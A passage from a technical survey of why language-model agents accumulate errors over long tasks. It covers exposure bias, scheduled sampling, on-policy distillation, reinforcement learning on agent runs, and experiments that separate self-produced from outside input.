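Longer lists reduced accuracy the most in both models. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far less than the lengths at which researchers usually study long-context degradation. They also led the model to write 1.42 times as much, so the drop may come from longer reasoning as well as from having to find the right entry in a longer list. Asking for more values had no clear effect on Qwen3-8B but reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy. Some of gpt-oss-20b's failures were runs with no readable answer, and when Zhao excluded those, the effect shrank to 8.2 points.

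The hazard also rose within runs. In one experiment, among runs that were correct through step 18, Qwen3-8B failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. The model also completed the 48-step task without an error far less often than it would have if the second half had been no harder than the first. These figures count only first errors, so wrong values in earlier answers can't have caused those errors, but mistakes that the model made and corrected in its reasoning might have contributed.

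When Zhao gave the model the true value at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its failure rate returned to that of a short task. Each part of the new task had shorter lists and none of the model's earlier reasoning, and the experiment does not show which change helped. The method works only if someone can verify the value at the halfway point.

These experiments tested two open models on one kind of arithmetic, not agents. But the error rate at a given step depended on the length of the whole task, which counts against LeCun's premise in a way that a gradual change in *e* along a text would not. A developer could not have predicted performance on long tasks by measuring per-step accuracy on short ones and raising it to a higher power.

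### Do agents get worse as they go?

Several studies report that agents' error rate rises during a run, or that success falls faster with length than a constant error rate would predict. The strength of this evidence depends on which runs and tasks the studies combined.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, on four kinds of artificial task at up to five lengths. A constant error rate per step best described the decline in performance in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of the long runs to 0.44 in the last third. That average apparently includes runs that had already gone wrong. On some of these tasks, an early mistake makes every later step wrong, so accuracy would fall through a run even if the agent made no new mistakes. To detect a rising rate of new mistakes,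 accuracy would have to be measured only among runs that were still correct.

The paper's success rates by length are more informative, because they compare longer and shorter versions of the same kind of task. In one test, an agent had to follow a chain of links that it could discover only one at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 100% of runs with four links, 87% with eight and 13% with sixteen. If the error rate per link were constant, 87% at eight links would mean 76% at sixteen. The steeper drop is consistent with an error rate that rises during a run, but also with Zhao's finding that every step becomes harder in a longer task.

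Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the context, because cutting the context made success fall faster. But on a task that requires the agent to remember its earlier results, cutting the context may also remove information it needs. The paper's projections for real benchmarks are less reliable. It gives an average step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The 42% may be an average over models and tasks with very different reliabilities, which would mix easy and hard cases as the pooled success curves do.

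Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, compared 396 tasks in four groups, from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. They concluded that success falls faster than a constant error rate per step predicts. They assumed that the long tasks, which take people half an hour to two hours, had four times as many steps as the short ones. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks, so a constant rate predicts that it would solve 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the long ones. It solved 22%. But for the strongest models in the study, success mostly fell more slowly than a constant rate predicts, or about as fast. DeepSeek V3, for example, solved 85% of the long tasks, while the same calculation predicts 74%.

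The groups also contain different tasks, and the time a task takes people is a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. Some document tasks that took people 45 to 60 minutes required only four to eight tool calls. Llama 3.3 70B did better on the longest tasks (55%) than on the next-longest (37%), which could not happen if the longer tasks were continuations of the shorter ones.

GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of runs on the short tasks and 25% of runs on the longest ones. This suggests difficulty at the start rather than a buildup of errors, since an agent that fails on the first subtask has had little time to accumulate them. Either long tasks tend to have harder beginnings, or a long task makes its first part harder to carry out, as in Zhao's experiments. Khanal and colleagues instead take the increase as a sign that errors persist once made.

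Testing models on repetitions of one simple operation avoids mixing easy and hard tasks. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on such tasks stays high up to some length, usually between 10 and 300 repetitions, and then drops sharply. The context window limit did not cause the drop, since the models had room for far longer texts. To explain it, Hou and colleagues borrowed a model from the physics of magnets in which an error at any position makes errors at all other positions more likely. This physics model treats the influence as mutual, whereas in a language model later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. The sharp drop is good evidence against a constant error rate that is the same for every length, but it doesn't show whether earlier errors or length itself caused the drop.

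Comparing runs of the same model on the same task is a better test of whether errors lead to more errors. Wang and colleagues cite Lee's analysis of repeated runs on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark. After a tool call that departed from the usual route, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. Differences between tasks can't explain this, but an unusual route is not always a mistake, and one run may reach a harder part of the task than another. The running-sum experiment is still better evidence because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

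### What is left of the argument

LeCun's formula is correct for a fixed rate of fatal errors, and the recovery model leads to the same conclusion, since any such rate above zero makes success unlikely once the output is long enough. But that length need not be short or stay fixed. To have an even chance of success over 100,000 tokens, a model can average no more than one unrepaired error in about 144,000 tokens. Agents in 2026 often complete requests that need hundreds of tool calls, so either fatal errors have become very rare or the models repair most of their errors, neither of which LeCun's slide allowed for without a major redesign.

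Developers can also reduce the rate of fatal errors without changing how the model writes. Wang and colleagues point to a 2025 system by Meyerson and colleagues that completed a task of a million steps. It split the task into small parts, checked each for errors and chose among several answers by vote. Without repair, a system would need to make fewer than seven errors per ten million steps to have an even chance of completing a million steps correctly. The system's language models still wrote one token at a time, but none of them continued a long text of its own unchecked. This was possible because each part's answer could be checked separately, which is not true of most writing or research.

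The argument is stronger when a user needs near-certainty. If the hazard is constant, the tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time are about one seventieth as long as those it completes half the time, and the Weibull fits give an even smaller fraction. A developer can't safely extrapolate the limit from short tests, because the steps may get harder in a longer task. Zhao recommends running some benchmark tasks at two lengths and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed point, which would measure any such change directly.

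## Training a model on its own outputs

If a model writes badly after its own text because it was never trained on such text, developers can include that text in training. They then have to decide where the prefix comes from and what the model should learn to write after it. The second decision is harder because a training text shows how its author continued from their own words, but not how to continue from a mistake the author never made.

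| Method | Who writes the prefix | What the model learns to produce next |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | People or another model | The next token of the same text |
| Scheduled sampling | The training text and the model, mixed token by token | The next token of the original text |
| Sequence-level reinforcement learning | The model | Whatever earns the whole text a high score |
| On-policy distillation | The model | What a teacher model would write after that prefix |

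### Scheduled sampling

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) introduced a small change to teacher forcing. Before each prediction, the training program gives the model the true previous token with probability ε, and otherwise the token the model has just predicted. The target is still the next token of the training text. The probability ε starts close to 1, because an untrained model would produce only noise, and falls as training goes on.

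A small LSTM trained this way to caption photos scored 30.6 BLEU, compared with 28.8 for teacher forcing, and the method helped win a captioning contest in 2015. Replacing the model's tokens with random words gave 29.2, so about a fifth of the gain came from noise in general rather than from practice on the model's own mistakes. Using the model's own tokens throughout training lowered the score to 11.2.

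The method's weakness is that its targets still come from the training text, even when the model has written something different. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a training text that reads "I took a long walk". If the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the target for the fifth word is still "walk", so the model learns to write the word twice. DAgger avoids this by having the expert choose the target for the situation the learner has reached.

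Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that the problem goes beyond a few awkward sentences. Suppose half of all training texts read "hot tea" and the other half "cold beer". When the program replaces the first word with one the model sampled, that word has no connection to the text that supplies the second. After its own "hot", the model therefore sees "tea" as the target half the time and "beer" the other half. If *P* is the true distribution and the model already has the first word right, the prediction *Q* that minimizes the training loss is

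$$Q(x_2 \mid x_1) = \varepsilon\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) + (1-\varepsilon)\,P(x_2)$$

With ε at one half, the best model writes "tea" after "hot" only 75% of the time, and a quarter of its texts are wrong ("hot beer" or "cold tea"). As ε approaches 0, the share of wrong texts rises to half because the model learns to ignore the first word. More data or a larger network would not help. Huszár suspected that the method had done well on captions partly because its users stopped training before the model reached this solution.

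Huszár proposed a different objective for models meant to write realistic text, the KL divergence from the model to the data. This is the reverse of the divergence that teacher forcing minimizes, and it penalizes a model for writing text that would be improbable in the real data. Huszár considered it impractical because the true probability of a sentence the model has just generated is unknown. On-policy distillation addresses this by using a second language model to estimate that probability.

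### One score for a whole text

Ranzato and colleagues, who introduced the name "exposure bias", trained the model using its own prefixes, without token-by-token targets. The model writes a whole text, and a program scores it against a reference. REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method, then makes every token in the text more probable if the score was better than expected and less probable if it was worse.

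A model with random parameters would almost never write anything that scores well, so the MIXER algorithm begins with ordinary teacher forcing. It then lets the model write only the last two or three tokens of each text, then a few more, until the model writes all of it. MIXER raised translation scores from 17.7 to 20.7, compared with 20.1 for a form of scheduled sampling. On headlines, scored with a similar measure called ROUGE, MIXER raised the score from 13.0 to 16.2, while scheduled sampling lowered it to 12.2.

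Part of this gain came from rewarding the model on the measure used in the test. When Ranzato and colleagues rewarded the headline model for BLEU instead, it scored 15.1 on ROUGE, below the 16.2 of the model rewarded for ROUGE but above the 13.0 of teacher forcing. The model rewarded for ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, compared with 8.2 for teacher forcing and 9.3 for the model rewarded for BLEU. Both MIXER models had trained on their own prefixes, so this training did not guarantee a better score on a measure other than the reward. The 15.1 doesn't show how much the prefixes contributed either, since BLEU and ROUGE both count word sequences shared with a reference.

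A single score also contains little information, because it marks an answer as wrong without identifying which of a thousand tokens made it wrong.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation gives a verdict on every token. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, developed it by treating distillation as imitation learning with an expert that the learner can question. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* described a simple version that works as follows:

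1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given to each token, after the student's own words up to that point. It doesn't write anything.
3. The training program compares the two models' probabilities and calculates a penalty for each token.
4. The program adjusts the student's parameters to make tokens with high penalties less likely.

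With *S* for the student, *T* for the teacher and *c* for the prefix the student has written, the penalty for a token *x* is

$$d(x) = \log S(x \mid c) - \log T(x \mid c)$$

Averaged over the tokens the student might write, this is the reverse KL divergence at that position:

$$\mathrm{KL}(S \,\|\, T) = \sum_x S(x \mid c)\,\log\frac{S(x \mid c)}{T(x \mid c)}$$

It is zero only if the two models give the same probabilities. For example, in the running sum from the first section, the student should write 4, 11, 16 but writes 4, 12, 17. The probabilities below are invented.

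| Token the student writes | Prefix | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 3.40 |
| 17 | 4, 12 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

If 11 is the only alternative to 12, the student gives 11 a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gives it 0.98, so the penalty for writing 11 would have been −0.90. The average penalty at this step is 0.60 × 3.40 − 0.40 × 0.90, or about 1.68. Training reduces this average by moving probability from 12 to 11.

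The second token, 17, is also wrong, but it gets almost no penalty because the teacher, like the student, gives 17 a high probability after 12. Thinking Machines Lab shows the same pattern in a real response. A trick question asked how many whole ice cubes were left in a frying pan, and the student treated it as arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalized the phrases that began this approach. They did not penalize the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from those phrases.

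The method therefore trains the student to avoid the slip, but to repair it only if the teacher would. If the teacher tends to carry on from a mistake, the student learns to do the same. In the example, if the teacher had put most of its probability on 16 after the prefix 4, 12, then 17 would have had a high penalty.

The simple version ignores a token's effect on the prefixes that come after it. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive the gradient of the full objective, in which each token's penalty also includes those of later tokens. The 12 in the table would then have a penalty of 3.58 instead of 3.40. Thinking Machines Lab left out later penalties because including them had not improved its results.

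### Scores and costs

Thinking Machines Lab started with a version of Qwen3-8B-Base that had been fine-tuned on 400,000 examples from a larger model. It scored 60% on the AIME 2024 math contest. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 training steps, using about 77,000 prompts. The company estimated that ordinary fine-tuning would need about 2 million examples to reach the same score. On-policy distillation used a ninth of the computation estimated for that fine-tuning if the examples already existed, and about a thirtieth if the estimate included generating them with the teacher model. Nobody ran the larger fine-tuning job, so both savings depend on extrapolation.

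The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained on text generated by teacher models.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Solved at least once in 64 tries | Hours of processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 90.0% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
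| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

The student wrote its own prefixes in both reinforcement learning and distillation, so the difference comes from the feedback. Reinforcement learning made the student more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, while distillation also helped it solve new ones. The comparison somewhat favors distillation, because the stronger teacher has to be trained first.

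### Separating the prefixes from the loss

On-policy distillation trains the student on prefixes it generated itself, but it usually differs from fine-tuning in two other ways. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of single tokens, and it minimizes reverse instead of forward KL divergence. An improvement over fine-tuning therefore doesn't measure how much harm exposure bias was doing.

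Agarwal and colleagues varied the share of student-generated training text independently of the divergence. On translation and school math, training entirely on the student's own text worked best, and math scores generally rose as the share increased beyond 25%. Their models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the teacher model for math solved only 27.9% of the test problems.

Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, ran a cleaner test with Qwen3 models. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on either its own prefixes or the teacher's, using either forward or reverse KL divergence. They ran all four combinations with responses of up to 128 tokens and again with up to 4,096. The table gives the average change in math accuracy, in percentage points.

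| Change, with everything else the same | 128-token training | 4,096-token training |
|---|---|---|
| Student's prefixes instead of the teacher's | about 0.05 | 3.55 |
| Reverse KL instead of forward KL | 3.68 | 1.21 |

Zhao and colleagues report an average gain of 1.80 points from using the student's prefixes, which implies a gain of 0.05 points in short training. Exposure bias predicts such a small gain because a student cannot stray far from the teacher in 128 tokens, so it hardly matters whose prefix it sees. In 4,096 tokens, the student can stray far enough for the prefix to matter. In short training, the loss had a larger effect than the prefixes, so a developer comparing only the usual pair of methods could easily have credited the prefixes with a gain that came from reverse KL.

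Training on the student's prefixes takes more computation, because the student has to keep writing new text, while training on the teacher's prefixes can reuse stored text and probabilities. In one comparison at equal computation, the teacher's prefixes gave better results for this reason. Reverse KL also made the student very sure of its choices, which left later reinforcement learning with little variety to work on. One student trained with reverse KL fell from about 45% to 36% on a math test during reinforcement learning, while its counterpart trained with forward KL rose from about 40% to 45%.

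A student can also become less sensitive to its own prefixes without seeing them in training. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* trained students on the teacher's text to predict both the token the teacher had written and the teacher's full probabilities for the next token. Compared with training on full probabilities alone, this made students match the teacher less well on the teacher's prefixes, but it reduced the extra loss on their own prefixes by a larger amount. The paper attributes this to the fact that some tokens, such as a plus sign in a calculation, have to be exactly right, and training on a single token concentrates probability on that token. The mixed methods beat on-policy ones in the paper's tests and cut training costs by a factor of 9.7.

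### When the teacher reads text it would never write

In on-policy distillation, the mismatch affects the teacher instead, because it has to evaluate student-written prefixes that are unlike its own. Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *O²PD*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher finish math solutions begun by a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The teacher solved 85.8% of the problems when working alone, and the student solved 73.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell as the student's part of the solution got longer.

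Some of this fall is unavoidable. If the student's part were the whole solution, the teacher would have nothing left to write and would also score 73.8%. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a marked fall on solutions that the student got wrong, but some of that is unavoidable too, since accuracy on those must reach zero by the end. Improving the teacher while keeping the prefixes fixed would give better evidence. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) trains the teacher by reinforcement learning to reach correct answers from student-written prefixes before distillation begins. To the extent that this works, the prefixes could still lead to correct answers and the teacher lacked practice with them.

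In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang and colleagues call the teacher's difficulty "reversed exposure bias". Their evidence is that the teacher consistently gave the student's tokens less probability than the student did, so its feedback mostly discouraged those tokens. But this holds on average for any two models that differ, because KL divergence can't be negative. Their remedy doesn't depend on that argument. When the teacher's probability for a step drops too low, the program goes back to the last sound step and has the teacher continue from there. The student then trains on text that contains its own mistake followed by the teacher's correction. Accuracy rose by about 3% on average.

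A teacher model may be only slightly better than its student at continuing a long response that the student began. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had the teacher take over at various points in student responses of more than 16,000 tokens. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 it was only 2 points higher. Training worked best with responses of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With a limit of 15,000, the student's output became erratic first at the ends of responses and then progressively earlier.

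Most of the student's improvement also comes from training on the early tokens. In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026), a student trained on whole responses scored 40.0% on AIME 2024. A student trained on only the first 1,024 tokens scored 34.8%, while students trained on only a later stretch of the same length scored between 15.8% and 23.8%. Zu and colleagues got better results by training on the first fifth of each response than on the whole response, and the student's agreement with the teacher also rose on the rest of the response, which wasn't used in training.

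These results suggest that on-policy distillation mostly keeps students from going wrong early on. If it worked mainly by teaching them to recover from accumulated mistakes, the later tokens should have been the most useful, but they weren't. The results don't prove this explanation, since students may learn little from later tokens only because the teacher's feedback there is poor.

### Students and teachers with different habits

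A higher-scoring teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with two teachers. One was a version of the student improved by reinforcement learning, and training with it closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. The other had 7 billion parameters and scored slightly higher than the first teacher, but the student learned nothing from it.

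They then reversed the first pairing, making the improved model the student and its own earlier version the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. With the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher, the student got worse by almost the same amount, even though that teacher scored higher than the student. On-policy distillation trains a student to write what the teacher would write, whether or not that leads to more correct answers.

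In successful runs, the overlap between the two models' 16 most likely next tokens rose from about 72% to 91%. In failed runs it did not change. A student that gives almost no probability to the teacher's top token will rarely generate it, so the penalties can make the tokens it does generate less likely without steering it to the better one. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's own responses first helped considerably. Some teacher forcing may therefore be useful before training a model on its own outputs.

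These problems are harder for agents, because a bad action changes the teacher's next observation as well as the text. In *DASH-OPD*, Xia, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 students on ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. Plain on-policy distillation raised the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter student only from 16.21% to 16.36%, though its average score for partial progress rose from 38.4 to 43.7. They then let the teacher take over whenever the two models had disagreed strongly over several turns, and return control once they agreed again. This raised the success rate to 22.4%, close to the teacher's 23.0%. Each figure comes from one attempt per task after a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

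### Reinforcement learning on full agent runs

Reinforcement learning on agent runs doesn't need a teacher model. The model works through a task in a test environment, with its own thoughts, commands and mistakes in the context, and a program rewards the run if it passes a final check. The model's earlier mistakes affect what it observes later, as they would in actual use. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) uses "strictly on-policy" only for runs by the current version of a model. But training systems that generate runs and update the model in parallel often use runs from a slightly older version.

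The original definition of exposure bias no longer fits a model trained on its own outputs. Those outputs may still be unlike anything in pretraining, so an agent's context should be called off-distribution only relative to a specific stage of training. A mismatch remains between the runs the model produced in training and the runs it produces in use.

No published study seems to have directly measured how this training affects exposure bias. A good test would plant the same mistakes in the history given to an agent before and after its reinforcement learning, and compare how much its accuracy falls in each case. The nearest evidence is the running-sum experiment, in which Qwen3 models resisted planted errors only with thinking switched on. But their training had also included text from teacher models, and the task had no environment that a mistake could damage.

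### What this training can leave out

Developers limit how long an agent works during training to save computation, but users may let it work for much longer. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on four-action workflows failed on longer ones, though models trained on sixteen-action workflows completed most workflows of that length. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that training on longer stretches of terminal work was associated with more successes in which the agent ran into a problem and fixed it, but the benefit leveled off. Increasing the length from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens added one such success, for a total of 83, and made successful runs about a fifth longer. Both papers used supervised training on existing runs, so they show that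 length matters but not how well reinforcement learning generalizes to longer tasks.

**Rare mistakes.** Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in one run out of 100,000. In a training stage of 50,000 runs, the mistake has a 61% chance of never occurring, but a product that handles a million runs a day will produce it about ten times daily. The problem grows as training succeeds, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gets less training on them.

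*Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) reported a similar effect in on-policy distillation. After 40 training steps, 99.15% of the prefixes sampled from the original student had become less likely under the trained student. Almost any training would have that effect on the exact texts a model previously generated, so the student's remaining difference from the teacher is more informative. The average KL divergence between their predictions after these prefixes had fallen from 0.774 to only 0.448. The student had therefore become less likely to generate the prefixes before it finished learning how the teacher would continue them.

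A reward given at the end of a run favors recovery only if some runs go wrong, recover and then succeed. Many training systems compare a group of runs on the same task and reinforce those that did better than average. If an agent always makes the same mistake on a task and recovers 2% of the time, the chance that no run in a group of eight recovers is 0.98⁸, or 85%. In that case, all eight runs get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. On an easy task, the model gets the reward by avoiding the mistake, so it never has to recover.

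A run that recovers from an error gets one reward for all its steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains that this reward doesn't show which choice made the difference, and that an agent's run contains many more choices than a math solution. Training on a model's own runs can cure repetition, but it can also cause it. The survey describes an earlier study in which agents trained on such sparse rewards settled into repeating a few safe actions, a pattern called an "echo trap".

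Developers can deliberately give models the missing practice in recovering from errors. Training with planted errors does this for single questions, with the uneven results described earlier. For agents, *ReflectPO* (2026) restarts runs from chosen points, gives the agent hints about what went wrong, and trains it on the recoveries that follow. The paper reports that trained agents could find and correct some of their mistakes without hints, but it still calls recovery an open challenge.

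## How much of an agent's unfamiliar input does it produce itself?

Training a model on its own runs prepares it only for the kinds of input those runs contain. If agents make most of their errors in response to their own text and the results of their own actions, developers can generate that input before release by running the model. But this training won't fix most errors if they come from unfamiliar files, websites and requests.

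No published study appears to have measured how an agent's unfamiliar input divides between these sources. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and listed the open measurement problems they consider most important. The list includes how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the software around it, but not how much of its unfamiliar input the agent produces itself. Existing studies measure parts of this share, and their results depend on what they count.

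### Where each part of the context comes from

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) represents an agent's run as a single sequence:

$$C_1, G_1, R_1, G_2, R_2, \ldots, G_K, R_K$$

Here *C*₁ is the system prompt and the user's request, each *G* is text that the model generated, and each *R* is the environment's response. Outside input is the request plus the parts of the responses that would have been the same if the agent had changed nothing. The other parts describe states that the agent's actions caused. For example, when the GPT-5 agent built its website in the wrong folder, git produced the error message, but the agent caused it. A single response can contain both kinds of information, as when a test log might list forty old failures and one that the agent's last edit introduced.

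"Unfamiliar" also has to be defined relative to a stage of training, since a text can be unlike the data from one stage and like the data from another. The entries in the table are inferred from how each stage works, and nobody has measured them.

| Source | Compared with pretraining text | Compared with fine-tuning data | Compared with reinforcement-learning runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside input | Familiar in kind, except for new or private material | Familiar if the examples covered similar tasks | Familiar if the test environments resembled real ones |
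| The agent's own text | Unfamiliar, since long records of an agent's attempts are rare | Partly unfamiliar, since other writers' solutions contain few mistakes | Familiar, except for rare mistakes and longer runs |
| States its actions caused | Error messages are familiar, but this agent's half-finished work is not | Familiar only if other writers' actions led to similar states | Familiar if the same mistakes did the same damage |

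### Three measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is the share of tokens that comes from each source. A researcher could also measure how improbable the tokens from each source are under the model, or how much they reduce its accuracy.

Improbability uses the penalty from the first section, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token. If text comes from a source *P* and a model *M* reads it, the average penalty is

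$$H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M)$$

where *H*(*P*) is the unpredictability of the source itself, and the KL divergence is the extra penalty due to the difference between source and model. When a model samples text at temperature 1, it is itself the source, so the second term is zero. On average, its own text is exactly as improbable as its own predictions imply. A monitor that looks for a rise in this second term will therefore find nothing in the model's own writing, however far that writing has drifted from anything people write.

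Suppose an agent's context contains 10,000 tokens. The agent wrote 7,000 of them, each with a probability of 0.95, and the other 3,000 came from outside, each with a probability of 0.30. The agent's own text then makes up 70% of the tokens but only 9% of the total surprisal (negative log probability). Suppose also that one of its early sentences names the wrong configuration file, and that correcting it would raise the agent's success rate from 40% to 70%. A dozen highly probable tokens would then cause half of the agent's failures. These numbers are invented, but GPT-2's loops show a similar pattern. Always picking the most likely token gave GPT-2 more excess error than any form of sampling did.

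A model can also do worse with its own text in the context than with another model's. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on conversations with ten questions about a passage. One model answered the first nine questions, then either the same model or another answered the last. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1 to 3 points higher on the last question after each of the other models' answers than after its own, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored up to 4.5 points lower. Most of these differences were not statistically significant individually, but for each of the two models, all eight were in the same direction. Knowing that another model wrote the earlier answers is therefore not enough to predict that they will lower a model's score.

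### What fills an agent's context

Tool output makes up most of the context in the agents that researchers have measured. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports that when SWE-agent, an open-source programming agent, worked on 50 tasks, tool output made up about 84% of an average turn, and the model's reasoning and commands made up the other 16% or so. Tool output was also the largest part of the context in real users' sessions with more recent systems such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

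The model's share is larger in some settings. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran two open models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, in Anthropic's Claude Code software on five benchmarks. For each token the model wrote, the context gained an average of 1.5 to 7.3 tokens of new input, depending on the model and benchmark. If those ratios held over whole runs, the models would have written 12% to 40% of the added text.

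Tool output can include text that the agent's own model wrote. If an agent writes a file and later reads it back, the text enters its context as tool output. So do reports from subagents, which are copies of the agent that handle part of a task. On one benchmark, a Qwen subagent's report added about 1,700 tokens to the main agent's context, all counted as tool output although the same model had written them.

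An agent's errors add more of this text. With thinking off, Gemma4-31B tried to edit files 2,757 times on a data-analysis benchmark, and 95.4% of the edits failed. One run lasted 786 turns. Each failed edit returned an error message, which would count as environment text in a token count. Yuan and colleagues also found that failed runs usually had larger contexts than successful ones. For Qwen3.6-27B with thinking on, failed runs on terminal tasks averaged 79,200 tokens and successful ones 44,400. Harder tasks would produce the same difference, since agents take longer on them and fail more often.

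The source that produces most of the tokens doesn't necessarily cause most of the harm. Lindenbauer and colleagues replaced all tool output more than ten turns old with a short placeholder and kept the agent's own reasoning and commands. Across five model setups on 500 tasks, the success rate changed by between −4.0 and +2.8 percentage points, and only the 4-point drop was statistically significant. Old tool output therefore made little net difference, though losing useful information may have cancelled out a gain from removing distractions.

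Nobody appears to have published the matching measurement of probability, which would compare the penalties on an agent's own text with those on its tool output over a run. The formula above predicts no mismatch for the agent's own text, so the tool output figures would be more informative.

### Splitting the lost accuracy

Accuracy matters most to users, and measuring its loss requires an experiment. A healed history repairs only the record, but an agent's files or database may need repair too. Let *A*(first) be the agent's accuracy at its first step, *A*(actual) its accuracy at a later step, and *A*(repaired) its accuracy at that later step after experimenters have corrected both the record and the environment. Then

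$$\text{self-produced share of the loss} = \frac{A(\text{repaired}) - A(\text{actual})}{A(\text{first}) - A(\text{actual})}$$

Take an agent with 90% accuracy at its first step. The table gives illustrative figures for its accuracy at step 100.

| | Files as the agent left them | Files repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Record with the agent's mistakes | 50% | 70% |
| Record corrected | 55% | 80% |

The agent has lost 40 points by step 100. Repairing its entire history recovers 30 of them, so the self-produced share of the loss is 75%. The other 10 points remain lost.

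How the 30 points divide between the record and the files depends on which the experimenters correct first. Correcting the record first gains 5 points, and repairing the files then gains 25. Repairing the files first gains 20, and correcting the record then gains 10. Both orders are legitimate, and they give different splits because a false record does more harm when the files no longer match it. In the experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, which used real agents, correcting the record alone made things worse because the wrong value was still in storage.

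Outside input does not account for all of the remaining 10 points either. A corrected record is still long, and the agent wrote much of it. Later steps may also be harder than the first. The formula therefore measures only the harm from mistakes and their consequences, not any harm from the length of the agent's own text.

Researchers have done the text half of this experiment on tasks such as the running sum, where a program can compute the correct history. A real programming task can be solved well in many ways, so there is no single correct history to substitute. The closest experiments remove the history instead of correcting it.

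### Handing a run to another model

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much of an agent's unfamiliar input it produces itself. A cheaper model started tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and a stronger model took over partway. The stronger model received either the full record of the run and the edited files, or only the edited files and a note that an earlier agent had worked on the task. For comparison, it attempted the same tasks from the beginning. The table gives success rates averaged over seven handover points.

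| Models | Record and edits | Edits only | Fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, then Sol | 67.5% | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.7 | 69.2% | 72.4% | 79.2% |

The GPT model lost 16.2 points by continuing the run instead of starting fresh. Dropping the record recovered 12.2 of these points, or 75%, and the edits account for the other 4.0. The Claude model lost 10.0 points, 3.2 from the record and 6.8 from the edits. So on the same benchmark, text did more harm than environment in one pair of models and less in the other.

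Neither answer applies directly to an agent continuing its own run. Here a different, weaker model had written the text, and the record also contained tool output, some of it from outside. The edits-only version included information about the new model's predecessor, while nothing in the full record indicated that the model had changed. Ganz and colleagues also ran each version only once per task.

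They then reversed the order, so the cheaper model took over from the stronger one. Dropping the record now lowered the success rate, from 81.0% to 75.4% for GPT and from 65.6% to 60.9% for Claude. A record can therefore help or hurt the model that takes over, depending on how capable that model is and how capable the model that produced the record was.

The loss also depends on the task. On 200 questions that required web searches, GPT-5.6 Sol continued from the full record of the cheaper model's search and recovered 95.8% of the performance gap between the two models. A bad search query doesn't change the web, so Sol had no damage to repair, and the cheaper model's text alone did little harm.

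### Starting again

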